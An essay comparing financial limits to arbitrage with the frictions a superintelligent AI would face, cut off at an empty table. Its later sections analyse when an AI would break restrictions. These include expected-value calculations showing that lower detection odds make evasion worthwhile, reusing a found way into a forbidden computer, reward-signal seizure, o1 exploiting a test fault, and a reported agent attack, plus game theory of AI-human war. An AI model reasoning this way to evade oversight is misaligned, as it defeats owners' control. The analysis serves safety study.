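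Linnainmaa and Moreira matched the model to data on how many young funds close and how long funds forbid withdrawals. They estimate that the average manager who opens a fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of expected return a year to protect her reputation. Among managers who survive the first year, the figure falls to 0.8 points. Both estimates already assume that funds choose the best possible withdrawal rules. Nobody observed the trades that managers avoided, so the accuracy of these estimates depends on the model.

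### Smaller gaps in ordinary markets

Researchers have published hundreds of characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to a company's assets. *The Limits of the Market-wide Limits of Arbitrage* examines 100 of them and finds that portfolios based on them earned roughly 0.7% to 0.8% a month more than a standard model of risk predicts. That is 8% to 10% a year, which looks like a large profit to leave untaken.

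Some of the profit that traders seem to leave untaken never existed. If researchers test enough patterns, a few will look profitable by luck, and those are the ones that get into journals. Suppose a pattern earned 10% a year in the data used to discover it, 8% between the end of those data and the paper's publication, and 5% afterwards. The first fall suggests that luck had inflated the original figure, because traders hadn't yet read the paper. The second suggests that traders then acted on the paper. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff made this comparison for a large set of patterns in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) and found that returns fell in both steps but didn't disappear.

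Trading costs use up much of what is left. Suppose a trader holds $100 of the shares that a pattern favours and has sold short $100 of those it disfavours. If she has to replace half of each group every month, she buys and sells $200 of shares in total. At a cost of 0.3%, she pays 60 cents to earn 75 cents. If the pattern changes slowly and she replaces only a twentieth of each group, she pays 6 cents. In *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies* (2023), Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov found that the average predictor earned almost nothing once they accounted for both trading costs and the fall in returns after publication.

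The currency markets are a harder test, because they are enormous and measuring the gap requires no guess about value. Under covered interest parity, a dollar deposit should earn the same as a yen deposit with the rate for changing the yen back into dollars agreed in advance. Suppose dollars earn 5% a year, yen earn nothing, and $1 buys ¥150. A trader with $100 can have either $105 or ¥15,000 in a year. The two are equal if she can agree today to change the yen back at ¥142.86 to the dollar. If the agreed rate is ¥142.40, she gets $105.34, so a bank that can borrow dollars at 5% gains 34 cents on every $100.

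Before the financial crisis, such gaps were tiny. During and after it, economists found large and persistent ones for all major currencies. One reason is that regulators now require banks to fund part of every asset, however safe, with shareholders' money. If that part is 3% and shareholders want 10 percentage points a year more than lenders do, the trade costs the bank an extra 30 cents, leaving a net gain of only 4 cents. A gap of this size can therefore persist even though every bank can see it.

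Prediction markets are smaller and newer, and traders have to find many of the gaps by reading. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied arbitrage on Polymarket, where people bet on elections and other events through a blockchain. If "yes" contracts on the only three candidates in an election cost 50, 30 and 17 cents, a trader can buy all three for 97 cents and be sure of getting $1. But she has to buy all three before the prices change. If the third contract rises to 21 cents after she has bought the other two, the full set costs $1.01 and completing it guarantees a loss. Other gaps lie between separate markets whose outcomes are logically connected, so a trader has to work out from the wording that one bet implies another. Saguillo and colleagues call finding and using such gaps at scale a sophisticated technical challenge.

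Even a sure gain of 3 cents may not be worth taking. If the election is nine months away, 3 cents on 97 is about 4% a year, and the trader might earn that on a government bond without the risk that the platform fails. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites two recent papers by Gebele and Matthes on such obstacles. One is about contracts that look equivalent but aren't interchangeable, and the other is about money that stays locked up until a bet settles.

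Software that reads well could close gaps that traders overlook, but it is hard to measure whether it does. FutureSearch's 6% gain on Kalshi suggests that some prices there were wrong, and each purchase presumably moved a price slightly towards the company's estimate. The gain doesn't show whether gaps on Kalshi have shrunk. To find out, researchers would have to compare the gaps before and after AI traders arrived, and make the same comparison in similar markets that these traders had not entered, because changes in fees and the number of human traders could also affect the gaps. They would also have to check for new errors, because many programs built on the same model could make the same mistake at once.

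### How wide a gap can stay open

The cost of waiting explains much of the difference between the 4 cents left in a currency trade and the $63 left in 3Com. Suppose a trader buys $100 of one asset and sells short $100 of an identical one. She pays 20 cents in trading costs and has to deposit $100 that could earn 15% a year elsewhere.

| Time until the gap closes | Trading costs | Cost of tying up the deposit | Smallest gap worth closing |
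|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $0.20 | $0.06 | $0.26 |
| Three months | $0.20 | $3.75 | $3.95 |
| Two years | $0.20 | $30.00 | $30.20 |

When a price gap closes quickly and reliably, traders can repeat the trade many times a year with the same money, so they will remove any gap much larger than the cost of trading. A gap that closes slowly can survive at a hundred times that width, even if every trader acts sensibly. A trader who also has to pay a borrowing fee, or who might have to sell early, needs a still wider gap to make the trade worthwhile. If traders can't borrow the expensive asset at all, their costs set no limit on how wide the gap can become.

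These figures apply to an outsider who has to build the trade from nothing. People who already owned Palm shares had to pay only the ordinary costs of selling them and buying 3Com, yet many still passed up $63 on every 3Com share they could have bought. A large gap can therefore last even when some people could profit from it at almost no cost. This can happen if those people don't notice the gap or are hoping for a quicker profit, and everyone who wants to close it lacks the shares or the money.

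## Which of these frictions would also bind a superintelligence?

Many owners of Palm shares passed up a gain of $63 because they didn't notice it. A bank that ignores a 34-cent gap in the currency market, when closing it would cost 30 cents, gives up only 4 cents. Similarly, an AI may be inefficient relative to a human if it overlooks a better option that the human sees, but it makes no mistake by passing up an option that would take more resources than it yields.

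Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these market frictions with the ones a superintelligence would face. The comparison here is an inference from two separate literatures, one on limits to arbitrage and the other on agents whose thinking uses up time and computation.

### The cost of thinking

A trader pays for research in salaries, and an AI system pays for it in computing power and delay. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two standards for such an agent. By his Type I standard, an agent reasons in line with decision theory, whatever the reasoning costs. By his Type II standard, it also takes that cost into account. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, turned the second standard into a quantity that a program can estimate, the expected value of computation:

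value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computing.

Their example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program has to advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing and she gets no help, her heart may stop. If they aren't and she is put on the machine, she may stay on it for a long time and catch pneumonia. The program can calculate the chance of lung failure from a large network of medical facts, but an exact calculation may take too long.

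Suppose that withholding a ventilator she needs does 40 units of harm, and using one she doesn't need does 10. The program should then recommend the ventilator whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. Its rough estimate is 30%, so it would recommend the ventilator, with an expected harm of 7 units. A full calculation would change the estimate to either 10% or 50%, with equal probability. At 10% the program would advise against the ventilator, with an expected harm of 4 units, and at 50% it would recommend it, with an expected harm of 5. The average is 4.5, so the full calculation would reduce expected harm by 2.5 units. If each minute of delay adds 1 unit of harm, the calculation is worth running only if it takes less than two and a half minutes. If it could only change the estimate to 25% or 35%, it wouldn't reduce expected harm, because the program would recommend the ventilator either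 way.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald with extending this idea to a whole series of computations. After each one, the agent decides whether to run another or to act. Russell and Wefald used the method to guide a program that played the board game Othello. Hay and colleagues prove a simple limit on how long such an agent should think:

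average number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / cost of one computation.

In the hospital example, perfect information would reveal whether her lungs are failing and reduce the expected harm from 7 units to 0, so it is worth 7 units. If each step of the calculation adds the equivalent of 0.01 units of harm, the best policy takes at most 700 steps on average. Dividing the harm per step by a thousand raises the limit to 700,000 steps, but as long as each step adds some harm, the agent will act on some questions before it has settled them.

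The limit applies to the average, so a single decision can take much longer. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, an agent knows that one option works half the time and that another works either a third or two thirds of the time. It can simulate the second option to find out which. If the simulated successes and failures keep balancing out, the agent should keep going, so no fixed number of steps is always enough. The total computation can look excessive for the decision, even though each step was worth taking when the agent took it.

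A real agent will also misjudge when to stop thinking. A program that evaluates only whether the next computation is worth the resources it uses tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several computations. According to *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017), choosing computations perfectly is intractable. A superintelligence would therefore have to use approximate rules for deciding how long to think, and these could make it miss gains worth finding.

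*Defining Intelligence* (Russell 2017) offers a standard that a finite machine can meet. A machine with limited speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, and the one that does best in the intended environments is "bounded optimal" for that machine. This is a different property from efficiency relative to humans. A bounded optimal program on a pocket calculator would still miss plans that a child could suggest, and a program that wastes most of an enormous computer's capacity might find every plan a human could without being bounded optimal.

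### When to stop looking

An agent often has to find its options before it can compare them. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem in which a searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward, and pays a fee for each one she opens. She knows how likely each possible reward is, can open the boxes in any order, and keeps only the best reward she finds.

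Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between keeping it and paying to open the box. If she doesn't mind waiting, the reservation price z of a box with fee c and reward x satisfies

c = E(max(x − z, 0)).

She should always open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop once she has found a reward that exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

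Now let the supply of boxes be unlimited and each reward be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A new box beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. So

c = (1 − z)²/2, which gives z = 1 − √(2c).

| | Each look costs 0.005 | Each look costs 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher stops at | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Average number of looks | 10 | 100 |
| Average reward taken | 0.95 | 0.995 |
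| Average cost of the search | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average net gain | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At a hundredth of the cost, the searcher on average looks in ten times as many boxes, and her reward falls short of the maximum by 0.005 instead of 0.05. The shortfall is proportional to the square root of the cost, so it disappears only if looking is free. This shortfall is a hidden gain, because better boxes exist and she would take one if she knew which it was.

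These figures show the direction of the effect, not its size. Weitzman lists several unrealistic assumptions in his model, including that opening one box teaches the searcher nothing about the others. A superintelligence would probably learn a great deal about them. If it understood why one battery design failed, it might rule out a thousand others without examining them.

Intelligence also speeds up some parts of a search much more than others. An AI could design a million drugs in the time a chemist takes to design one, but finding out whether a drug is safe to take for five years may still require giving it to people for five years. Better predictions would reduce the number of trials needed without shortening each trial.

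### Can a human use what the agent missed?

The agent in the second column may look inefficient because it usually leaves a better box unopened. To show that it is inefficient, a human has to say which box to open, not just point out that better ones exist.

If she picks a closed box at random, its average reward is 0.5. The agent already has at least 0.99, so her advice would nearly always make it worse off. She could look inside some boxes first, but suppose each look reduces her reward by 0.005. If the agent holds exactly 0.99, one more look improves on that by 0.00005 on average, a hundredth of the reduction.

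A large group could find a better option than the agent's, but not profitably. If the agent holds 0.995 and a thousand people each open one box, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them finds something better. But they spend 5 units altogether for an improvement of at most 0.005, so after subtracting the cost of the search, they lose about a thousand times as much as they could have gained.

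An agent can face search costs and still be efficient relative to humans, mainly because it doesn't have to search every possible strategy. Arbital requires only that it search at least as wide a space of strategies as humans could. If a human can find an option with five minutes' thought, an agent that thinks faster and uses fewer resources should find it with very little effort. The options it misses should mostly be ones that would have taken people even more effort to find.

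The argument assumes that the agent can check anything people can check, and at less expense, but sometimes it can't. Someone who lives beside a field has seen it flood every spring. An AI choosing a warehouse site may have no record of the floods and would have to send somebody to inspect the field. The neighbour learned about them at no extra expense, so she can improve on the AI's choice at a profit. An efficient agent would treat asking the neighbours as one more box to open, with a small fee and a fair chance of a useful answer. It would still do worse than a neighbour it had no reason to ask or who refused to tell it.

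People can also misjudge a search when they see only part of it. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a chance of 20%, otherwise nothing |

With interest at 10% a period, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9, although most people would develop alpha first because it is cheaper, faster and less risky, and saves more on average. Starting with omega is better because the company can still develop alpha if omega fails, whereas if it starts with alpha and saves 100, trying omega as well is no longer worthwhile and it gives up the chance of saving 240. An observer who saw an AI start with omega and fail, as it would four times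 out of five, might well conclude that the AI had made a mistake.

### Risk, resources and execution

Even an agent that had finished searching would face uncertain results. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* argues that a superintelligence would be much better than we are at finding structure in the world but would not be omniscient, and would often have to try something to learn whether any structure was left to use. More ability therefore reduces risk only as far as the available evidence allows.

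An agent may reject a visible gain because of the remaining risk. The cautious investor with only $100 gained nothing by paying $100 for a share that pays $104 on average. If she had $10,000, the same purchase would be worth about $3.96 to her. A powerful agent with plenty of resources would therefore accept small risks that a poorer agent would refuse, and a risk-neutral agent would accept them however little it had.

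An agent of either kind should still be careful about losing its ability to act. Weitzman applies his rule to a digging machine that may break down after it finishes a mine. Suppose one mine holds 100 kg of gold and has a 10% chance of breaking the machine, while another holds 30 kg and has a 2% chance. The rule is to divide each mine's gold by its chance of a breakdown and start with the mine that has the higher ratio. The ratio is 1,000 for the large mine and 1,500 for the small one, so the machine should dig the small mine first, for an expected total of 128 kg instead of 127. An observer who saw it pass the larger mine might think it had overlooked the gold.

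Limited resources have a similar effect. Imagine an AI system with 100 hours of computing time and twenty tasks that take ten hours each, worth 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1. It should do the best ten and leave the task worth 10, even though doing that task would be better than doing nothing. If the system becomes twice as fast, it can do all twenty. But it may also discover new tasks worth 50, and then it may make sense to leave the old ones undone again. More ability makes each hour more productive, and therefore too valuable to spend on small gains.

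An AI can relax this limit by copying a program that already understands convertible bonds, which takes only more hardware. Traders would need years to train a second expert. The AI would still need someone to supply the hardware and would have to choose what each copy should do.

Execution costs are the fees, energy, delay and side effects of carrying out a plan. A more capable agent will usually find ways to reduce them, which makes smaller gains worth pursuing. But other people set some of these costs. A superintelligent trader at a bank would still face the 30-cent charge on the currency trade, because it comes from the bank's capital rules. And the more an agent buys, the more it raises the price it pays, so the cost of moving the market grows with its wealth.

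### Gains that arrive too late

Many traders avoid profitable trades because they will be judged before the profit arrives. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of shares that are cheap relative to a company's earnings or assets. Buying such shares had beaten the American market in about 60% of years, and much more reliably over five-year periods. If yearly results are independent and follow a bell curve, a 60% chance of beating the market over one year becomes about 71% over five years and 79% over ten. A manager whose reputation depends on next year's result therefore faces a much riskier bet than one who can wait.

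An AI could have a short horizon because of its preferences. A system that cares only about its score on the current task gains nothing from a benefit that arrives next year, and more intelligence wouldn't change that. This isn't strictly a friction, because efficiency is relative to the agent's own preferences. A human who suggests a more profitable ten-year plan hasn't shown that the system is inefficient, because the plan serves a goal the system doesn't have.

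A superintelligence could also have a short horizon because its owners may replace it. Suppose it can earn $1 million for a project now or $1.5 million in ten years, and each year there is a 10% chance that its owners replace it and drop the longer plan. It has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years, so the later payment is worth about $520,000 on average, and the AI should take the $1 million now.

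But unlike a fund manager, who wants to collect her own fee, an AI may want only the result. If its successor would continue the plan, the AI doesn't need to be there when the plan succeeds, so the risk of being replaced gives it no reason to hurry. Keeping good records of its reasoning could make its successor more likely to continue the plan.

### Running on other people's resources

An AI would be most like Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs if it depended on people who owned its computers, paid for its projects and judged it by results. Like the arbitrageurs' clients, these people might not understand the AI's plans well enough to tell a bad plan from a good one that had started badly.

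Suppose an AI runs a company's warehouses. It could reorganise them, which would cost $10 million in the first year and save $5 million in each of the next four, for a total gain of $10 million. Or it could make small improvements worth $1 million a year, or $5 million altogether. If there is a chance q that the owners see the first year's loss and cancel the reorganisation, its expected value in millions is

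10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q.

The AI should choose the small improvements if q is above 25%. An engineer who knows that the reorganisation would work can see the AI pass up $5 million. But the reorganisation is better only if the owners stay patient, and the AI may know the owners better than she does.

Greater ability could reduce this friction or increase it. A more capable AI might find a plan with no early loss, or explain the reorganisation so well that the owners stop worrying. But Shleifer and Vishny's problem arises because arbitrageurs understand things that their clients don't. As the AI improves and its plans become harder for its owners to follow, they have to judge it more by results, so the friction could grow.

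A good reputation makes clients less likely to withdraw their money after a loss. In the earlier example, where skilled managers lose heavily in one year out of five and unskilled ones in three years out of five, a single heavy loss halved the client's confidence. If the client had been 99% sure of his manager's skill, his confidence should have fallen only to 97%. Shleifer and Vishny expect established funds to earn more than new ones because clients of established funds leave their money in when the best opportunities arrive.

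An AI might earn such a reputation much faster than a fund manager can. Her clients see one result a year, but a company can run an AI system on twenty independent test problems in an afternoon. With the same odds as before, a system that fails four of the twenty is about 800 times more likely to be skilled than unskilled. This faster testing is the most important difference from finance, but it helps only if the tests resemble the real task and the AI behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

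Withdrawals also do less damage outside a market. In a market, they can force sales that make a mispricing worse, but an owner who cancels a warehouse project wastes only what he has spent and doesn't make other companies' warehouses less efficient. If many companies use the same AI system, though, one public failure may lead them all to withdraw support at once. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs have this problem too, since those who specialise in one market hold the same positions and so lose clients at the same time.

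A trader may also hide her best ideas from rich backers who could use them without her, as in Kondo and Papanikolaou's model. An AI that wants the warehouses to run well, and doesn't care who gets the credit or the money, loses nothing if its owners copy the plan. It has a reason to keep secrets only if it wants something its owners don't, since they might then stop it.

The AI may be worse off than a fund manager in other respects. A manager can replace a client who leaves, but the AI may have only one owner, who can retrain it as well as cut its budget. Shleifer and Vishny say that arbitrageurs who invest their own money can go by a trade's expected return rather than last year's returns. An AI that acquired its own money and computers could do the same.

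### Acting together

Some plans work only if enough others join at the right time. The five funds that each waited for the rest before short-selling an overpriced share faced this problem. Suppose a project needs five AI agents. Each gains 10 if all five join, and an agent that joins a failed attempt loses 10. An agent should join only if it thinks the chance that all four others will join is above 50%. If each of them independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is 41%, so the agent should stay out. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all four join rises to 66%, so the agent should join. A small improvement in reliability can therefore determine whether the project happens.

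Copies of one program could reach that level more easily than human traders. If they have the same information and goal, each can expect the others to decide as it does, and they would have less reason to hide ideas from one another. In Makarov and Plantin's model, traders who could together use every opportunity still work alone, because a colleague who learns a method becomes a rival. Copies with a common goal aren't rivals, although copies that work for competing companies might be. People are harder to coordinate. A superintelligence could tell a million people at once to sell a house or move a factory, but each would still have to believe it and expect the others to act.

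### Telling a friction from a mistake

| Friction | Counterpart for an AI | Does more ability shrink it? | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost | Computing and experiments needed to find options | Yes for thinking, less for experiments | Hidden |
| Irreducible risk | Results that no available evidence can predict | Only as far as the evidence allows | Visible, not worth taking |
| Limited resources | Computing power, money and machines with better uses | Partly, but each hour also becomes more valuable | Visible, not worth taking |
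| Short horizon | A goal or a period of control that ends before the payoff | Not if it is part of the goal | Visible, not worth taking |
| Dependence on backers | Owners who may stop a plan after a bad start | It could shrink or grow | Visible to the AI, hidden from its owners |
| Execution cost | Fees, energy, delay and side effects | Usually, unless others set the cost | Visible, not worth taking |
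| Acting together | Other agents or people who must move at the right time | Yes among copies, less with people | Visible, but its timing is hidden |

Only the search cost hides a gain from the AI, and a human can usually exploit that gain only if she knows something that the AI can't easily find out. With the other frictions, the AI may know all about the option and still be right to refuse it. Arbital's standard for an efficient agent applies "given the options the agent has available", and a five-year plan isn't really available to an agent whose owners will cancel the plan after one year. If the owners trust the engineer more, she might be able to carry out the plan herself and take a gain that the AI can't, but this wouldn't show that the AI chose badly.

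Someone defending an AI could abuse this reasoning by inventing a friction for every apparent mistake. The remedy is to measure the friction separately or remove it, as with the toll that might explain a delivery van's slow route. If the AI supposedly stopped searching because computing was too expensive, its owners can compare the price of another hour with what the hour might have gained, or give it the hour free and see whether it finds the option. If the owners sign a contract to fund the reorganisation for five years, and the AI believes them but still chooses the small improvements, fear of cancellation no longer explains its choice. The engineer would then have good reason to think the AI had made a mistake or wanted something else.

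## Would frictions keep an AI from defeating a restriction for a small gain?

Designers place restrictions on AI systems, such as a limit on computing power or an off-switch. Traders leave a mispricing alone when it is too small to cover their costs, but a common argument in AI safety is that designers can't count on an AI to leave a restriction alone when it has little to gain by getting round it.

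### What counts as a gain

The argument has three premises:

1. The AI always chooses the available option with the highest expected utility.
2. It knows of a way round the restriction.
3. It would gain something by using it.

The conclusion is that the AI will defeat the restriction, however small the gain. Critics of coherence arguments dispute the first premise, but suppose it is true.

An AI that maximises expected utility would defeat a restriction for any positive net gain, however small. This follows by definition, because net gain is what remains after subtracting every friction, including the value of whatever else the AI could have done with the same resources. A positive net gain therefore means that defeating the restriction has a higher expected utility than obeying it. The conclusion doesn't follow for gross gain, which is measured before frictions are subtracted. An AI that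 spends two hours of computing time to obtain one extra hour would have done better to obey.

AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximises a reward signal. Hutter expected programmers to control the signal and train the agent with it. According to Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get higher rewards by seizing the signal from them. Arbital adds that this wouldn't be a malfunction, since AIXI is designed only to maximise reward. But AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, and its design ignores the time and computing power that thinking takes. A real system would have to find a way to seize the signal and carry it out, and it might fail.

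### The price of getting caught

Suppose an AI system could use a forbidden computer for one night, which is worth 1 unit of utility to it. It keeps this gain whatever happens, but if its owners notice, they impose new limits that cost it 100. If there is a 2% chance that they notice, its net gain is

1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1,

so it leaves the computer alone. If the chance is 0.5%, its net gain is

1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5,

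so it uses the computer. In general, let g be the gross gain, p the chance that the owners catch the AI, L the loss if they do, and c all other costs. The attempt is worth making when

g > pL + c.

If the AI would lose 100 by being noticed and nothing else deters it, it ignores gains below 2 when p, its chance of being noticed, is 2%, but only those below 0.01 when p is 0.01%. An AI that gets better at avoiding notice will therefore start to break restrictions for gains it used to ignore. This makes good behaviour by a weaker system poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well, even if both have the same goals.

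More ability doesn't always narrow the range. If the owners use equally capable systems to watch the AI, p may not fall. A system with better prospects also has more to lose, and a loss of 1,000 would deter it from any gain below 5 even when p is 0.5%. But the threat of loss deters the AI only while somebody can impose it. If the AI could overpower its owners, L would be close to zero and only c would still deter it.

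A fixed cost also protects a restriction less than it seems to. Suppose finding a way into the forbidden computer has a fixed cost of 50 units to the AI. That wouldn't be worthwhile for one night, but the AI can use the same way in every night. If the chance of getting caught is 0.5% a night, it can expect 200 nights before its owners notice. It would gain 200 units over that time and lose 100 when caught, leaving it 50 ahead after subtracting the fixed cost. If the owners changed the safeguard every 50 nights, the AI could expect at most 25 units from each way in, so finding one wouldn't be worthwhile.

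Arbital repeats a real case from computer security. Companies used to send emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and presumably thought lost replies would do no harm. Then a man registered the domain and received all the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Few of the replies would have been worth any effort to obtain separately, but he got them all by registering the domain once.

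In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke the restrictions of a test and attacked another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

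Yudkowsky makes the boldest claim that a superintelligence would take small gains in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He was answering people who say that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. He imagines one building a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that captures all its light. Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it, and Yudkowsky expects that an AI that doesn't care about anything living on Earth wouldn't give up the sunlight for that reason either.

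He insists that the analogy is narrow. Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, so what he wants matters far more than how rich he is.

The argument assumes the AI has a use for all that light. Yudkowsky expects an AI with a complicated mix of goals to have at least one that it can always serve a little better with more energy. He also thinks companies will keep building systems that work harder, because those are more profitable. As an early sign, he cites OpenAI's o1 model. The target software in one of its security challenges had failed to start, and o1 used another fault in the test to get the answer instead of giving up. He also doesn't trust an AI that is content with "good enough", since creating a second AI that maximises might also be good enough for it.

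The fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ makes the gain look smaller than it is. A maximiser compares a gain with the effort needed to get it, not with its total wealth. Arnault might not cross Paris to collect $77, because his time is worth more. But the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 170,000 terawatts, thousands of times as much power as humanity uses, so an AI could put a great deal of effort into capturing it and still gain on balance. Sparing Earth may even take more effort. If the shell consisted of separate collectors, they would have to keep making way for Earth as it orbits the Sun.

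The AI's wealth does matter if taking the sunlight could start a fight, because the AI could lose that wealth. By the deterrence formula, a risk-neutral AI shouldn't risk its whole income to increase it by a fraction of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if its chance of losing everything is above one in 2.2 billion. So Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the AI is almost perfectly safe from retaliation. An AI that can enclose the Sun may be that safe from humans, though perhaps not from other superintelligences. Sparing Earth also carries a risk, since the people there might build a rival.

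### Trade, law and the cost of fighting

Critics reply that people with little money often get far more than $77 from billionaires by working for them. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if the cookie were worth that much to him, he would buy it from someone who charges less.

Economists answer this with the law of comparative advantage, under which a country can gain from trade even with a country that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

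| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 (makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns) |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 (makes 45 hot dogs) |

Freedonia saves one hour by trading Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania saves time too. But if Freedonia could save two hours by seizing Sylvania's land, it would do better to seize it. The law of comparative advantage compares trade only with leaving each other alone, not with seizure. It therefore doesn't rule out seizure by an AI, which might get more from our sunlight than from anything we could make with it.

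Other critics put more trust in property law. They argue that AIs could grow rich within the existing legal system, and might respect human property because a rule that let them take it could later let stronger AIs take theirs. The usual reply is that AIs could agree on a rule that protects only AIs. They would also have little reason to worry about the precedent if they expected the balance of power to stay the same. Property law is a friction for an AI only if someone can enforce it or AIs find it useful among themselves.

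Fighting is also wasteful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that both sides in a conflict should prefer a settlement that reflects their strength. Suppose two sides are fighting over something worth 100. The stronger side has an 80% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side can expect 70 from a war and the weaker side 10, so both would do better with any settlement that gives the stronger side between 70 and 90, which leaves the weaker side with up to 30. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 99% and it would lose only 1 by fighting, the weaker side can keep at most 2. A purely self-interested AI would therefore leave less to humans as it became stronger, just as it would break restrictions for smaller gains.

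Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states still fight. They have private information about their strength, which they may misrepresent, and they can't always trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs, because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure and an AI that suddenly becomes more capable may have no reason to keep a bargain it made when it was weaker. His proposed remedies include better measurement and a cap on capability improvements.

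Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to destroy or permanently disempower the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace is worth 5 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent gives the attacker 8 and the victim 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that the two sides could trade. If trade were worth another 4 to each side, peace would be worth 9, and neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

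Each side would still attack if it expected the other to attack, so they would also need some trust. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the proposal, explains that a bare promise of peace is much more fragile because it holds only under narrow assumptions. But the extra 4 exists only while humans have something to sell that AIs can't get more cheaply, which Yudkowsky doubts.

### Raising the cost

Designers who want a restriction to hold can make pL + c larger by building stronger barriers, watching the AI more closely, or giving it more to lose.

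Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) takes the last approach and proposes paying AIs for their work. An AI that expects its owners to modify it or shut it down anyway has little to lose by rebelling. But a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs to be risk-averse, ideally with the utility function

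u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. This utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of owning everything is worth at most 0.5. Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will really pay it. An offer of $394 is then enough to make cooperation slightly better than rebellion.

Too much risk aversion makes small thefts more attractive, however. Suppose the AI could instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success.

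| | Expected utility with α = 0.01 | Expected utility with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Steal $10 with a 99% chance of success | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The more cautious AI steals the $10, because it prefers a small gain that is nearly certain to a larger payment that humans may never make. Neither AI would cooperate if it thought a takeover was more likely to succeed than humans were to pay. Forethought accepts that its scheme may fail with extremely powerful AIs. It hopes to make deals with earlier ones, which would be less sure that a takeover would succeed and might suspect that an apparent opportunity was a test. Those AIs could then help make their successors safe.

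Penalties also cover only what the designers thought of. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official list, it looks for a new one. If heroin is worth 10 to the AI and cocaine 9.9, a penalty of 100 on heroin leaves it only 0.1 worse off. People often respond to new laws the same way, by finding something very similar that is still legal. Penalties can work in tic-tac-toe, because a designer can list every possible move, but nobody can do this for the real world.

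In a reply on the same page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed, but he saw the problem as a reason to build a different kind of AI. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design looks hopeless from the start.

### Removing the motive

Designers can try to reduce g, the AI's gain from breaking a restriction, to zero instead of making the restriction harder to break. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* says that designers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them. If an AI has an off-switch, they should ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist before they ask how to guard it. A barrier works only if the AI finds no way around it, and designers can't be confident of that when the AI may consider strategies they have never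 imagined.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to do without such a search. A directed AI with internet access uses it well because it wants to. A limited AI does nothing with the internet because its programmers haven't yet approved the internet as something to think about. Opposing an AI means cutting its connection and hoping it can't find another. Arbital still recommends such barriers as a backup, and compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't intend the core to melt.

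| | Raising the cost | Removing the motive |
|---|---|---|
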